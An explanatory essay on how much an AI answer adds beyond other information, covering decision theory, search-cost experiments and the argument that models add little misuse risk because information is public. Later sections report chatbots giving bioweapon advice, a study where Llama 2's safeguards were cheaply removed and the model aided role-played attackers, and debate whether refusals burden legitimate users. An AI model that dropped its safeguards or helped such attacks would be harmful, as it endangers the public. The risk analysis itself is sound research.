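For an ideal recipient, information that could not change a decision by itself never reduces the value of an AI answer, and it may increase it. If the other information H could not change the action by itself, then v(H) = 0, so the marginal value v(A|H) equals v(A,H). This is at least v(A), because two sources are never worth less to an ideal recipient than one. In the rare-disease example, the doctor's own flag could not lead to treatment by itself, but it made the AI's flag valuable.

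A source that changes the best action may or may not reduce the value of another source. Shah and colleagues show this with an abstract example that also fits a doctor whose patient has an infection, an allergy or neither. The doctor can treat the infection, treat the allergy or wait. Treating the right condition has a payoff of 12, treating the wrong one 0, and treating a patient who has neither 3. Waiting has a payoff of 9 if the patient has neither condition and 3 otherwise. There is one test for each condition. Each test is positive for three quarters of patients with its condition and one quarter of the others, and the two tests' errors are independent. Only the doctor's starting probabilities change from case to case.

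| Starting probability of infection, allergy, neither | Value of the allergy test alone | Value of the allergy test after the infection test |
|---|---|---|
| 1/11, 2/11, 8/11 | 3/44 (0.068) | 15/176 (0.085) |
| 1/4, 1/6, 7/12 | 1/16 (0.063) | 9/64 (0.141) |
| 5/12, 5/12, 1/6 | 5/2 (2.5) | 3/32 (0.094) |

In the top row, the patient is probably well and the doctor's best action is to wait. Even a positive infection test raises the chance of infection only to 3/13, or 23%, and waiting is still best. The infection test is therefore worth nothing by itself, but it makes the allergy test a quarter more valuable. A negative infection test, the more likely result, nearly rules out infection and leaves a choice between allergy and no illness. A positive allergy test is then a better reason to treat the allergy than it would be on its own.

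In the middle row, either test can change the decision. The doctor will treat the infection if the infection test is positive, and she will treat the allergy if she has only the allergy test and it is positive. The infection test still makes the allergy test 2.25 times as valuable. After a positive infection test, the allergy test is worth nothing because she will treat the infection whatever the allergy test shows. But after a negative infection test, the allergy test gains more than enough value to make up for this.

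In the bottom row, infection and allergy are equally likely and the doctor is almost sure to treat one of them. Both tests now help her with the same choice, and the infection test reduces the allergy test's value by more than 96%. If the infection test is positive, she treats the infection whatever the allergy result. If it is negative, she treats the allergy unless the allergy test is negative too, in which case she waits. The two 80% websites are substitutes for a similar reason. The first determines which part the householder orders, and the second can at most make the householder indifferent between the parts again.

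To see what happens between these cases, Shah and colleagues start from the middle row and raise the probability of infection, lowering the probability that the patient has neither condition by the same amount. The tests remain complements until the probability of infection reaches about 35%, then become substitutes. This is slightly before the doctor's best action without a test changes from waiting to treating the infection, at about 37%. Their examples suggest that sources tend to be substitutes when they bear on the same choice between two actions and complements when they bear on different choices, but Shah and colleagues say that nobody has yet found an exact rule.

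The paper is a preprint. Shah and colleagues checked its proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, so doubts about it mostly concern what the measure describes. They assume that the second source's accuracy does not depend on what the first one said, which is true only when the errors are independent. If the householder could order both parts and the second website copied the first, their formula would still give the second website a value of 6.2, when its real value is zero. The general result would still hold, because the short argument above does not depend on how the sources are related, but the numerical values would be wrong. Shah and colleagues also suggest that one source might be a substitute for a second while the second is a complement to the first. Their formula rules this out because it gives the same result in either order.

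The result also requires a fixed list of actions, so it does not apply to the forecaster, whose action changes whenever her beliefs do.

### Ranking two answers

People who say that one AI system gives better answers than another usually do not specify who will receive the answers. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when such a ranking holds for every decision. One signal ranks above another in the Blackwell order if it is more useful in all decision problems (*Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, 2022). Blackwell proved that this happens exactly when someone with the better signal could imitate the worse one by adding noise. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) formally defines such a noisy copy, which statisticians call a garbling.

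The AI answer, which is 90% accurate, ranks above the 80% accurate web search in this order. If the householder reversed the AI's answer at random one time in eight, the result would be right 80% of the time, the same as the search. A person with no other source should therefore never prefer the search, whatever she has to decide.

The ranking can fail when the householder has another source. *Selling supplemental information* (2025) describes a signal designed to correct the mistakes of one particular source. It reveals the truth whenever that source would lead to the wrong action, and otherwise only confirms that the action is right. Suppose the website behind the search result has a corrections page like this, which lists every boiler model for which its advice is wrong and names the right part. The page alone is worth 10, because 20% of householders find their boiler on it and the rest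 have to guess. The search and the page together are worth 50, because they make the householder certain. The AI answer and the page together are worth only 42, because the page settles the 20% of cases in which the search is wrong but leaves the AI at 90% in the others. A householder who can see the page should therefore prefer the search, even though it is less accurate than the AI.

Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024), in *Comparisons of Signals*, show that one source is worth at least as much as another in every decision, whatever other sources the recipient has, if and only if it meets a condition they call reveal-or-refine. Each of its possible messages must either reveal the state with certainty or refine the other source's message. A message refines the other source's if the recipient can tell from it exactly which message the other source would have given.

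The condition is sufficient because a recipient who knows the state needs nothing else, and one who knows what the other source would have said can do whatever she would have done with it. The condition is also necessary, since Brooks and colleagues prove that whenever it fails, the ranking is wrong for some decision and some further source. The corrections page is one such source. The AI answer leaves the fault uncertain and doesn't tell the householder what the website said, which she needs to know to make full use of the page.

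An AI answer meets the condition with respect to the website if it quotes the website in full and adds its own analysis, if it is always right, or if it gives a conclusive proof when it can and quotes the website when it can't. A better record alone is not enough. A new model that gets 95% of a benchmark's questions right, against 90% for the old one, does not rank above the old model for all recipients unless its answers also show what the old model would have said in every case they leave uncertain. Developers rarely design answers to do that, and benchmark scores don't measure whether they do.

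Limiting the kinds of decision does not help much in ranking signals. Statisticians have weaker ways of comparing signals, and some can rank more pairs because they apply only to narrower classes of problem. But Brooks and colleagues show that several of these reduce to reveal-or-refine when the ranking has to hold whatever other sources the recipient has.

The condition becomes more demanding when information arrives over time. Whitmeyer and Williams (2026), in *Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals*, consider a reader choosing between year-long subscriptions to two newspapers. She also watches television and occasionally hears from friends and relatives. They prove that one newspaper is the better choice for every such reader only if, by each day of the year, it has either given the reader all the information the other would have given by then or settled the question.

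They also show that the order in which sources arrive can matter. In their example, a person will change her plan only if two independent sources both favour the change. One source is right three quarters of the time and the other two thirds, and waiting to hear the second leaves her slightly worse off. She should hear the weaker source first, because she needs to wait for the second only if the first favours the change. The weaker source does so 60% of the time and the stronger one 65%. Her final decision is the same in either order.

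Reveal-or-refine is so strict because it allows for every possible collection of other sources. An evaluator who knows roughly what the recipients have often doesn't need it. Householders with no other source should prefer the AI answer to the search, but for those who already have the corrections page, the search adds more than the AI answer (40 versus 32).

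## Information a person could find and information a person would find

A corrections page that anyone with a browser could read is still not among a householder's sources if she has never heard of it. People who call information "already available" can mean any of four things, and the marginal value of a free AI answer that repeats it depends on which they mean.

The recipient of an AI answer may already know what it says. A householder who has just read a website's advice about her boiler gains nothing when an AI system repeats it.

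The information may be easy to find, like a museum's opening hours. A tourist who asks an AI for them saves a minute and arrives when he would have anyway.

Publicly available information may still take time or skill to find. The rules for a state benefit are usually on a government website, but a claimant might need an afternoon to work out which of them apply to her. People often use AI for this kind of work. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analysed conversations about political subjects and found that information seeking, writing and document processing accounted for 89.5% of users' messages. A substantial share of the conversations dealt with documents and institutions, including the sort of paperwork that public programmes often require of citizens.

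Some information is public but hard to find in practice. An engineer's report on a faulty valve may be stored in an archive, written in a language the householder can't read, or indexed under a technical term she doesn't know. She would not find it in any search she is likely to make.

The table applies these meanings to the householder with the broken boiler, for whom the information is worth 30. The cost of finding it is in the same units as the payoff.

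| Availability of the information | What she does without the AI | What a free AI answer adds |
|---|---|---|
| She already knows it | Acts on it | 0 |
| It costs 5 to find | Finds it | 5 |
| It costs 20 to find | Finds it | 20 |
| It costs 40 to find | Guesses | 30 |
| It is public, but she doesn't know it exists | Guesses | 30 |

### The cost of replacing an answer

The figures in the last column follow from a short calculation. Suppose the AI answer is the same as the website's advice, which is right 80% of the time, so that either is worth v = 30 to someone with no other source. Let c be the value of the money, time and effort it takes to find the website.

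Without the AI, the householder looks for the website only if it is worth more than it costs. She ends up with a net gain of v − c if she looks, and 0 if she doesn't. With the AI she gets v for nothing. The AI answer therefore adds

v − max(v − c, 0) = min(v, c)

If c is 5, she would have searched, for a net gain of 25, so the AI answer adds 5. If c is 40, she would not have searched, so the AI answer adds the full 30. A higher c would not raise this figure, because she can always guess instead of searching.

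When the search costs 5, the AI saves her the trouble of searching but doesn't change which part she orders. When the search costs 40, the AI raises her chance of ordering the right part from 50% to 80%. The shop that sells her the part would see no effect of the AI in the first case and its full effect in the second.

She also has to know that the website exists. If only half of all householders know about it and using it takes 5 units of effort, the AI answer adds 5 for those who know and 30 for those who don't, an average of 17.5. Doubling the effort to 10 would raise this average only to 20, so in this example knowing about the website matters more than whether using it takes 5 or 10 units. If the search took 40 units, nobody would use the website, so knowing about it would make no difference.

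The formula assumes, among other things, that the alternative is exactly as good as the AI answer. If the AI is right 90% of the time, as in the original example, its answer is worth 40. A householder who could have searched at a cost of 5 would have gained 25 after that cost, so the AI adds 15, of which 10 comes from the better answer and 5 from the search she no longer needs.

Another assumption is that the search will succeed. If it costs 5 but finds the website only half the time, it leaves her with an average of 10, and the AI answer adds 20.

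The AI answer must also be free and take no time or effort to get. If typing the question and reading the reply take 2 units of effort and the search they replace takes 5, the gain falls from 5 to 3. If they take more than 5, she should use the website.

Finally, she must judge v and c correctly before she decides whether to search. A householder who expects a five-minute search to take all evening will not search. The AI answer is then worth 30 to her, though an observer who timed the search would value it at 5.

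### How the gain is divided

An average can hide who benefits, because searching takes some people more effort than others. Suppose that finding the website takes 5 units of effort for 80 out of 100 householders and 40 for the other 20, perhaps because they read slowly or have never tried to diagnose a fault. The AI answer saves the 80 a total of 400 units. The other 20 would never have searched, so they gain the answer itself, worth a total of 600 in the same units. A fifth of the householders therefore receive 60% of the gain.

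On average, six more of the 20 householders order the right part, and the other 80 order what they would have ordered anyway. An evaluator who studied a typical householder would find a gain of 5, half the average of 10, and no change in the part ordered.

How the total gain is split depends on how many people face high costs. If only 2 householders in 100 did, they would receive 60 of the total gain of 550, or about 11%.

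The value an AI answer adds also depends on how much the information is worth to each person. A landlord with ten broken boilers of the same model might value it at 300. If searching costs 40, he will search, so the AI answer only saves him that 40. A householder who values the information at 30 won't search at that cost, so he gains 30 from the AI answer. The landlord gains only a third more, although the information is worth ten times as much to him. Similarly, a person with an idle question worth 3 won't spend 5 to look it up, and gains 3 when a chatbot answers it. The messages that Chatterji and colleagues classed as "asking" probably include many such questions, so a count of messages to chatbots doesn't measure how many searches they replaced.

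### Experiments with people who had to search

Chen, Jeon and Kim (2013), in *A day without a search engine*, measured how much effort a search engine saves. They turned a random sample of real search-engine queries into questions. Some participants looked for the answers on the web, and others used a university library without web access. Participants earned more money for better answers. On questions that both groups answered, web searches took 7 minutes on average and library searches took 22. On factual questions, 66% of the web answers and 43% of the library answers were correct.

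An earlier version, Chen, Jeon and Kim (2010), reports that web users answered 99.7% of the 305 questions, while library users, who had help from a reference librarian up to twice per session, answered 90.2%. The saving of 15 minutes per question therefore applies to someone already in a good library with a librarian at hand, and it excludes travel time. The questions also came from search engine queries, and many of the people who typed them would probably never have gone to a library to ask. The search engine gave those people answers they would otherwise have done without.

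The experiment could not measure that contribution because it paid everyone to search. Trials that compare AI with search engines usually have the same limitation. They require participants to look something up, so they measure what the AI adds for people who would have searched, but not how many people would have searched.

A trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, comes closer to measuring both. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), 1,147 UK residents rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each participant then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or a chatbot from the GPT, Claude or Mistral family, and rated all the statements again. The two topics that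 a participant did not research show how ratings change when people look nothing up.

Research made people better at telling true statements from false ones, by 0.26 on the scale of the paper's statistical model (95% interval 0.19 to 0.32). Using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed this effect by only 0.02. The interval for that difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13, so chatbots in the trial could have taught people anywhere from about a third less to about half more than search engines did. Chatbot users spent an average of 17.9 minutes on their two topics, and search users spent 19.8.

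The chatbot therefore saved about two minutes for a person who would otherwise have searched and made little or no difference to what she learned, while someone who would have looked nothing up gained everything she learned from it. The same team surveyed 2,499 UK adults just after the 2024 general election and estimated that up to 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to find information relevant to their vote. How much those voters gained depends on whether they would otherwise have searched, gone without the information, or relied on television, the most common source of political information.

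The trial compared older forms of both tools. The search engine lacked the AI-written summaries that most search engines now show, and the chatbots were not the newest generation, which can usually search the web.

A newer trial found no time saving. For *Search or Chat?*, Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) asked 194 people to research a familiar debate, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, using either a search engine or a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. The chatbot users spent 479 seconds on the task and the search users 329. Participants listed arguments for and against before and after their research. The chatbot users added an average of 2.77 new arguments and the search users 2.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Scores for the quality of their reasoning were nearly identical, at 2.82 out of 4 for the chatbot users and 2.85 for the search users.

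The extra time people spent with the AI may mean that they enjoyed the conversation or that they had to read long replies. If the time was a burden, the formula's assumption that getting an AI answer takes no effort was wrong here, and someone with a search engine would have gained nothing by switching. The trial was designed to detect a moderate difference and could have missed a small one. People also already know a lot about school uniforms, so they had little to learn from either tool.

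### Not knowing what to ask

The formula applies only once a person has a question. The patient whose two medicines interact could have looked up the interaction in a minute, but she had no reason to suspect it. She is like the householder who has never heard of the website. If a chatbot mentions the interaction while answering a different question, the effort of looking it up is no guide to how much she gains.

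A chatbot can also leave people less aware of what they could ask for. Since George Stigler's work in 1961, economists have assumed that searching takes time and effort, which suggests that people should find better options when they can ask for what they want in ordinary language. Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, tested this with 362 residents of New York and New Jersey, who each chose a live event from a catalogue of about 4,000. One group had menus for date and type of event and a simple search box, a second had only a chatbot, and a third had both the menus and a chatbot.

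The chatbot could recommend only events from the same catalogue, so it had no information that the menus and search box lacked. Participants then made a series of choices between a ticket to their event and various sums of money. To give them a reason to answer honestly, one in 20 received the option they had picked in a randomly selected choice.

Participants valued their chosen event at an average of $27.93 with the menus, $24.97 with the chatbot and $30.44 with both. The $2.51 difference between having both and having only the menus is a rare experimental estimate, in dollars, of v(A|H), here the value of a chatbot to someone who already has the menus. Adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimate is $3.52 with a standard error of $3.88, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −$4 to $11. The only statistically clear difference in valuations was between people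 who had both tools and people who had only the chatbot. Using the chatbot took 3.57 minutes, compared with 2.75 for the menus.

Allu and Kagan attribute the chatbot's poor result partly to the lack of a menu. People who could not see what kinds of event were available had to guess, and they often requested things the catalogue did not contain or searched too narrowly. People who wanted a particular artist, venue or team did as well with the chatbot as with the other tools. Replacing the oldest of three language models with newer ones made no measurable difference, but the models affected only the wording of the replies, because a separate system selected the events.

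*Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the diaries of people who spent eight days learning about nutrition with either ChatGPT or Google. About a third of ChatGPT users' entries described starting with a narrow question, often about their own weight or diet, compared with 4% of Google users' entries. Google users mentioned casual browsing in 44% of their entries, and ChatGPT users in 9%. Browsing is slow, which the formula counts as a disadvantage, but it is also how people come across things they did not know to ask about.

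### Not knowing which page is right

The formula assumes that the householder can recognise good advice. Suppose she finds two pages, the website that is right 80% of the time and a forum post that is right half the time. If she can't tell which is better and picks at random, she will order the right part 65% of the time. The search is then worth 15, or 10 after its cost of 5. If she knew that an AI answer repeated the better page, the answer would add 20, four times as much as the formula gives.

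But someone who can't judge web pages may not be able to judge the AI answer either. For *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 90 people in spring 2023 to make five choices between two cars for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. Fifty-one participants used a tool based on GPT-3.5, and the rest used a conventional search engine. The AI users took 1.6 minutes per choice and the search users took 3.4. On the first four choices, the two groups were about equally accurate, at 95% and 92%.

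For the last choice, the experimenters picked a car whose cargo space the model tended to get wrong. Accuracy fell to 47% among the AI users and stayed at 93% among the search users. Thirty of the AI users asked only one question, and all 23 of those who got a wrong answer acted on it. Nobody who saw a wrong answer went back to check it. At the end, the AI users rated their tool as reliable as the search users rated theirs.

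Whether the time saved was worth the mistakes depends on how often such cases arise. If one choice in 20 were like the last one and the tools were otherwise equally accurate, the AI users would lose about 2.3 percentage points of accuracy to save 1.8 minutes per choice. That might be a good trade when choosing a restaurant but a poor one when choosing a medicine. The experiment is weak evidence of how often current systems make mistakes, because GPT-3.5 is now obsolete and the tool built on it could not look anything up. It is better evidence of how people respond to a plausible answer that contains no sign of error.

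Diaries collected by Mittal and colleagues suggest that people still verify chatbot answers less than web pages. ChatGPT users described checking a claim against another source in 3% of their entries, compared with 19% for Google users. Google users mentioned judging a source by its credibility in 31% of their entries, while ChatGPT users never did.

### Questions that come in series

Many tasks require several facts, and the effort of finding them adds up. Suppose the householder needs five facts to order the right part. Each takes 8 units of effort to look up, and together they are worth 30 units of effort to her, but separately they are worth nothing. Finding all five would take 40 units, so she doesn't start. An AI system that answers all five questions with no effort on her part adds 30 units of value. An evaluator who checked the facts one at a time might conclude that she could easily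 have found each of them, and would miss that she would not have found them all.

The option to ask follow-up questions helps only people who use it. In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues used red highlighting to show some participants the model's low-confidence figures. Of the 19 participants without highlighting who asked the tool to compare the two cars in a single query, only 2 asked a meaningful follow-up question. With highlighting, most participants asked at least one more question. Accuracy on the hard choice was 26% without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting, and 58% when the tool also marked high-confidence figures in green.

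### Skill that an answer does not provide

A householder who knows that the valve has failed still has to fit a new one. If she manages this only half the time, the expected payoff from ordering the right part falls from 100 to 50, and the advice is worth 15 instead of 30. A lack of practical skill lowers v for both the AI answer and the website, whereas a lack of skill at searching raises c for the website alone. A chatbot that can look at her photographs and correct her as she works may supply part of the missing skill, and the website is then no longer an equally good alternative.

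The formula treats the effort of searching purely as a loss, but that effort can also build skill. Suppose the effort of a search is a loss of 5 to the householder, and that the search also teaches her something worth 8 to her the next time the boiler fails. She would then be better off by 3 if she searched, even when a free AI answer would tell her the same thing today. If she thinks only about the present repair, though, she will take the AI answer.

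The nutrition experiment tested for an effect of this kind. Participants were assigned either ChatGPT or Google, used it for at least ten minutes a day, and took a test at the end. The Google users added a term to each query to remove the AI summaries. The Google group averaged 12.86 out of 17 and the ChatGPT group averaged 11.62, a difference that chance could explain.

The gap was larger on a question that asked participants to interpret a nutrition label. Before the experiment, 62% of the Google group and 64% of the ChatGPT group answered it correctly. Afterwards, 95% and 57% did. ChatGPT had explained labels without giving users any to practise on, and some wrote in their diaries that they had wanted to see real ones. A few looked at packets in their own kitchens or planned to search Google for examples.

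The evidence is thin because only 35 of the 80 people who started the experiment finished it, 14 of them in the ChatGPT group, and the researchers compared the multiple-choice questions one by one. A much larger set of studies by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 participants, supports the same conclusion. Yu and colleagues report that, in these studies, people who learned from AI summaries gained shallower knowledge than those who searched the web, and that other people were less likely to adopt their advice.

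## The argument that a model adds little risk because its information is public

Some developers and commentators argue that an AI model adds little danger because the harmful information it could provide is already public. They reason that a person intent on harm would find the same information through a search engine or a library and use it, so withholding the model's answer prevents nothing.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made a version of this argument in July 2024 to defend releasing models that anyone could download. In a passage quoted in Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama*, he wrote that models learn from information already on the internet, so a discussion of harm should start with whether a model can do more damage than what Google can quickly retrieve. This is more careful than saying that everything in a model is public, because much public information takes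 a long time to find. Platformer thought the argument sound enough for models that could do little more than repeat what they had learned. But in July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, as Fortune (2025) reported. In August 2026 he said the company would resume releasing some open models, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

In April 2026, biosecurity experts told the New York Times that several chatbots had given them detailed advice on turning pathogens into weapons. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the outputs reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). If the information is public, the answer's marginal value v(A|H) may be small however good the answer is. If the answer is too vague to act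 on, even its standalone value v(A) is small, but the next model may give a more specific answer. Sceptics quoted in The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) add that making a deadly virus takes years of hands-on expertise, which no text can replace.

### What a refusal costs

The argument is strongest when we consider the people who ask for good reasons. An attacker who badly wants a piece of information will search for it even if that takes a lot of effort, so a refusal makes more work for him but doesn't change what he does. A student with only a mild interest will give up. The refusal has then stopped only the student, and a model may have thousands of students among its users for every attacker.

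Some scientists told the Times that tighter limits on what AI can do in biology could hold back medical breakthroughs, including new drugs. Brian Hie, a Stanford researcher who has used AI to design a virus that attacks harmful bacteria, said the same tools can serve good and bad purposes. Developers also have trouble telling which purpose a user has. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that someone who asks a model to find flaws in a program may want to repair them.

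A developer doesn't have to treat all users alike, however. OpenAI has controlled-access programmes in which approved researchers face fewer automated restrictions, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. These programmes make refusals less of a problem for people who qualify, though a curious student may not qualify.

The same reasoning can also count against the argument when an attacker needs many facts. The effort of finding them adds up, as it did for the householder who needed five. An attacker who would look up any one fact may give up on finding them all without the model's help.

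### Objections to the premises

Information can be public without an attacker finding it. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, argue that models help people judge quickly whether an idea is feasible, and that people are more likely to act on something that looks easy. They say they are not claiming that models provide information people could not get elsewhere. But someone with a vague grievance who would never spend a month in a library might continue if an hour with a chatbot made the idea look feasible.

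Defenders of the argument can reply that someone who is put off by a month of reading won't complete a project that takes years of practice. That is plausible for the hardest attacks, but much less so for a fraudulent email, which takes an afternoon.

An attacker may also not know what to look for. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot for its developer, told the Times that the chatbot "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". Relman is an expert, so the points it added were probably not obvious. But his account describes one exchange, and nobody checked whether an attacker using other sources would have missed the same points.

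Another objection is that selecting and combining public information adds information. Suppose a task has five steps, and each step has two published methods, only one of which works. Someone who can't tell which methods work has a 1 in 32 chance of guessing all five correctly. A reliable list of the working methods would let them choose correctly every time, even though every method on it is already published. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, compared a chatbot's statements about viruses with the scientific literature and found them broadly consistent with public knowledge. The statements did not amount to a complete protocol, but GNET was still concerned because the chatbot had gathered this knowledge in one place and made it accessible.

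Textbooks, courses and search engines also select and combine information, and few people would restrict them for that reason. A selection must also be reliable to be useful, and people in the study by Gopal and colleagues lost considerable time to the models' invented facts and citations. However, a chatbot can select material for the person asking, rather than for a typical reader as a textbook's author does.

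A long exchange with a chatbot may also add information even when a single answer only repeats public sources. Someone who follows a published method and fails has to work out what went wrong, and the page he followed may not cover his mistake. He can describe the result to a chatbot and ask what to change. An evaluator who compared only the chatbot's first answer with the page would miss any help that came later.

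Long exchanges give a company more chances to notice misuse, and OpenAI has banned accounts that asked about biological weapons and poisons. But Kapoor and colleagues note that if a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public, its developers can't observe by default how people use it. They also can't enforce refusals. Gopal and colleagues estimate that removing the safeguards from one such model costs about $200, whereas training it from scratch would have cost millions. Withholding an answer also prevents little if another model will give it, so the choice of baseline matters.

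### Uplift

Researchers who study misuse usually measure a model's contribution as uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a task from adding an AI model to a stated baseline of other sources, skills and tools. If success has a payoff of 100 and failure 0, an uplift of 10 percentage points adds 10 to the expected payoff. For an ideal recipient, this gain equals v(A|H), apart from any effort the model saves. Real people may gain less.

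The same uplift can look large as a ratio and small as an absolute increase, or the reverse. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80% both double the chance of success, but the first adds one success per hundred attempts and the second adds forty. An increase of 10 percentage points multiplies a 1% chance by 11 and an 80% chance by only 1.125.

The expected harm depends on the absolute increase in the chance of success, the number of attempts and the damage from each success. If an attack would kill a million people, raising its chance of success by 0.01 percentage points adds 100 expected deaths per attempt. The ratio between the chances of success with and without the model is still useful when evaluators can estimate how much the model helps but not how likely success was without it. They then need a baseline from another source to estimate the added risk.

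### How small gains multiply

Suppose a task has five independent steps and a person has a 50% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. If a model raises the chance at each step to 60%, the chance of completing all five rises to 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. Raising the chance at each step by a fifth makes the person about two and a half times as likely to finish.

If the model helped with only one step, the total would rise from 3.1% to 3.75%, a gain of about 0.6 points. An evaluator who tested the five steps separately and added up the gains would predict a total gain of 3.1 points. The actual gain from help with all five is 4.7 points, because help with each step raises the total more when the model also helps with the others.

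With ten steps instead of five, the ratio grows and the absolute increase shrinks. The chance of completing the whole task rises from about 0.1% to 0.6%. "Six times as likely" and "half a percentage point more likely" both describe that increase.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. Suppose that half of the people who try are skilled and complete each step 90% of the time, while the other half complete each step 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is still 50%, but about 30% of people finish all five steps, nearly ten times the figure from multiplying the averages. People can also try again after a failure. If everyone in the original example gets a second independent attempt at each step, 24% finish without the model and 42% finish with it. The ratio falls to about 1.8, but the absolute increase is four times as large as before.

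### A step that information cannot remove

The sceptics' point about hands-on expertise changes this calculation. Suppose that four of the five steps depend on information, and the fifth depends on practical skill and gives an untrained person only a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. If he has a 50% chance at each of the other four, he finishes about once in 16,000 attempts. Raising those chances to 60% makes this about once in 7,700. A model that guaranteed success at all four would raise his overall chance sixteenfold, but only to 1 in 1,000, so he would still almost certainly fail.

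If a bottleneck like this exists, guarding it may do more good than restricting information. Fortune (2026) reported on a letter urging Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their orders and keep records of them. Some already screen orders voluntarily. Such a rule would apply to buyers whether they got their information from a chatbot or a book.

Practical skill may depend partly on information, though. Gopal and colleagues expect that a model that can tutor honest researchers through a procedure could also tutor dishonest ones. If a tutor raised the chance of success at the practical step from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 and nothing else changed, the overall chance would rise tenfold.

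The bottleneck also differs between people. For a trained person with a 50% chance at the practical step, as in the original example, help with all five steps adds 4.7 points. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says the real risk depends on who gets the most help from these tools. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This is evidence that trained people seek such help, but it doesn't show how much they gain from it.

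### The dispute over control groups

The study by Gopal and colleagues shows how hard it was in 2023 to tell what a model added. They recruited 17 people around Boston, whose knowledge of biology ranged from none to graduate level, and asked them to play would-be bioterrorists. The participants spent one to three hours trying to find out how someone might obtain the 1918 influenza virus, which the researchers chose because most people now have some immunity to its descendants. Each participant could search the web and question two versions of Llama 2, a model that Meta had released openly. One version had its usual safeguards, and the other had been further trained to remove them.

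The version with safeguards refused nearly every openly malicious request. The other version usually tried to help, and all but one participant found it much more useful. Nobody obtained all the information needed, though one came close. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents.

Critics on online forums objected that no group had attempted the task with only a search engine. The comparison between the two versions measured how much information the safeguards withheld, but not how much either version added to what people could find on the web. The researchers had also built their checklist of necessary information from online resources and scientific publications, so a high score meant that a participant had collected public information with a model's help. Nobody knew how much others would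 have collected without a model.

Before governments restricted open models, the critics wanted evidence that people could not easily get the information elsewhere and that a lack of information was what had been stopping them. One of the study's authors replied that a search-engine group would have made the work more rigorous and accepted that the results did not show that open models of the time increased the risk, but maintained that later models would make fewer mistakes and act as cheap expert tutors. That forecast may well be right, but the hackathon provided little evidence for it beyond showing that safeguards are easy to remove. Later trials have included a search-engine group.

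### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor and colleagues defined marginal risk as the additional risk that open models pose to society compared with closed models, existing technology such as web search, or some other reference point. They set out six steps for assessing it and applied them to two kinds of misuse: automated searches for software flaws and the creation of sexual images of people without their consent.

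| Step | Searching for software flaws | Altering images without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or groups target people they know or public figures |
| Assess the existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping tools |
| Assess existing defences | Defenders use similar tools and pay outsiders to report flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software is widespread |
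| Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding with open models | Non-experts can make images of specific people, and have done serious harm |
| Judge how easily society can defend itself | AI also helps defenders find flaws | Platforms can restrict specialised models and images, but general models run on ordinary computers |
| State uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Safeguards in future models won't affect those already released |

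"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws and considerable for making non-consensual intimate images. The software judgement dates from February 2024 and rests on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders, so it can't settle the question for later models. The image case is a counterexample to a simple form of the public-availability argument. Photoshop had been available for decades, but open models still added considerable risk because they made such images much easier for unskilled people to produce.

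Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. Four, on targeted phishing emails, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, had no evidence of marginal risk. The one on biological weapons was the hackathon study, which also lacked an assessment of the existing risk. An incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, as Kapoor and colleagues say, but it can't show by itself whether open models increase the risk. A lack of evidence for marginal risk therefore doesn't prove the public-availability argument.

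The framework does not determine whether a developer should release a model. It has no method for weighing marginal risks against marginal benefits, and it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. It also doesn't specify the reference point, so two people can follow all six steps and disagree because one compares the model with a search engine and the other with a closed model. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) similarly advise developers and governments to compare a model with an appropriate base case before calling an increase in risk minimal or substantial.

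### Estimating the risk without AI first

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) put numbers on this comparison, using a procedure developed mainly on cyberattacks. They choose a scenario and break the risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They first estimate these factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if a model reached a given score on a benchmark.

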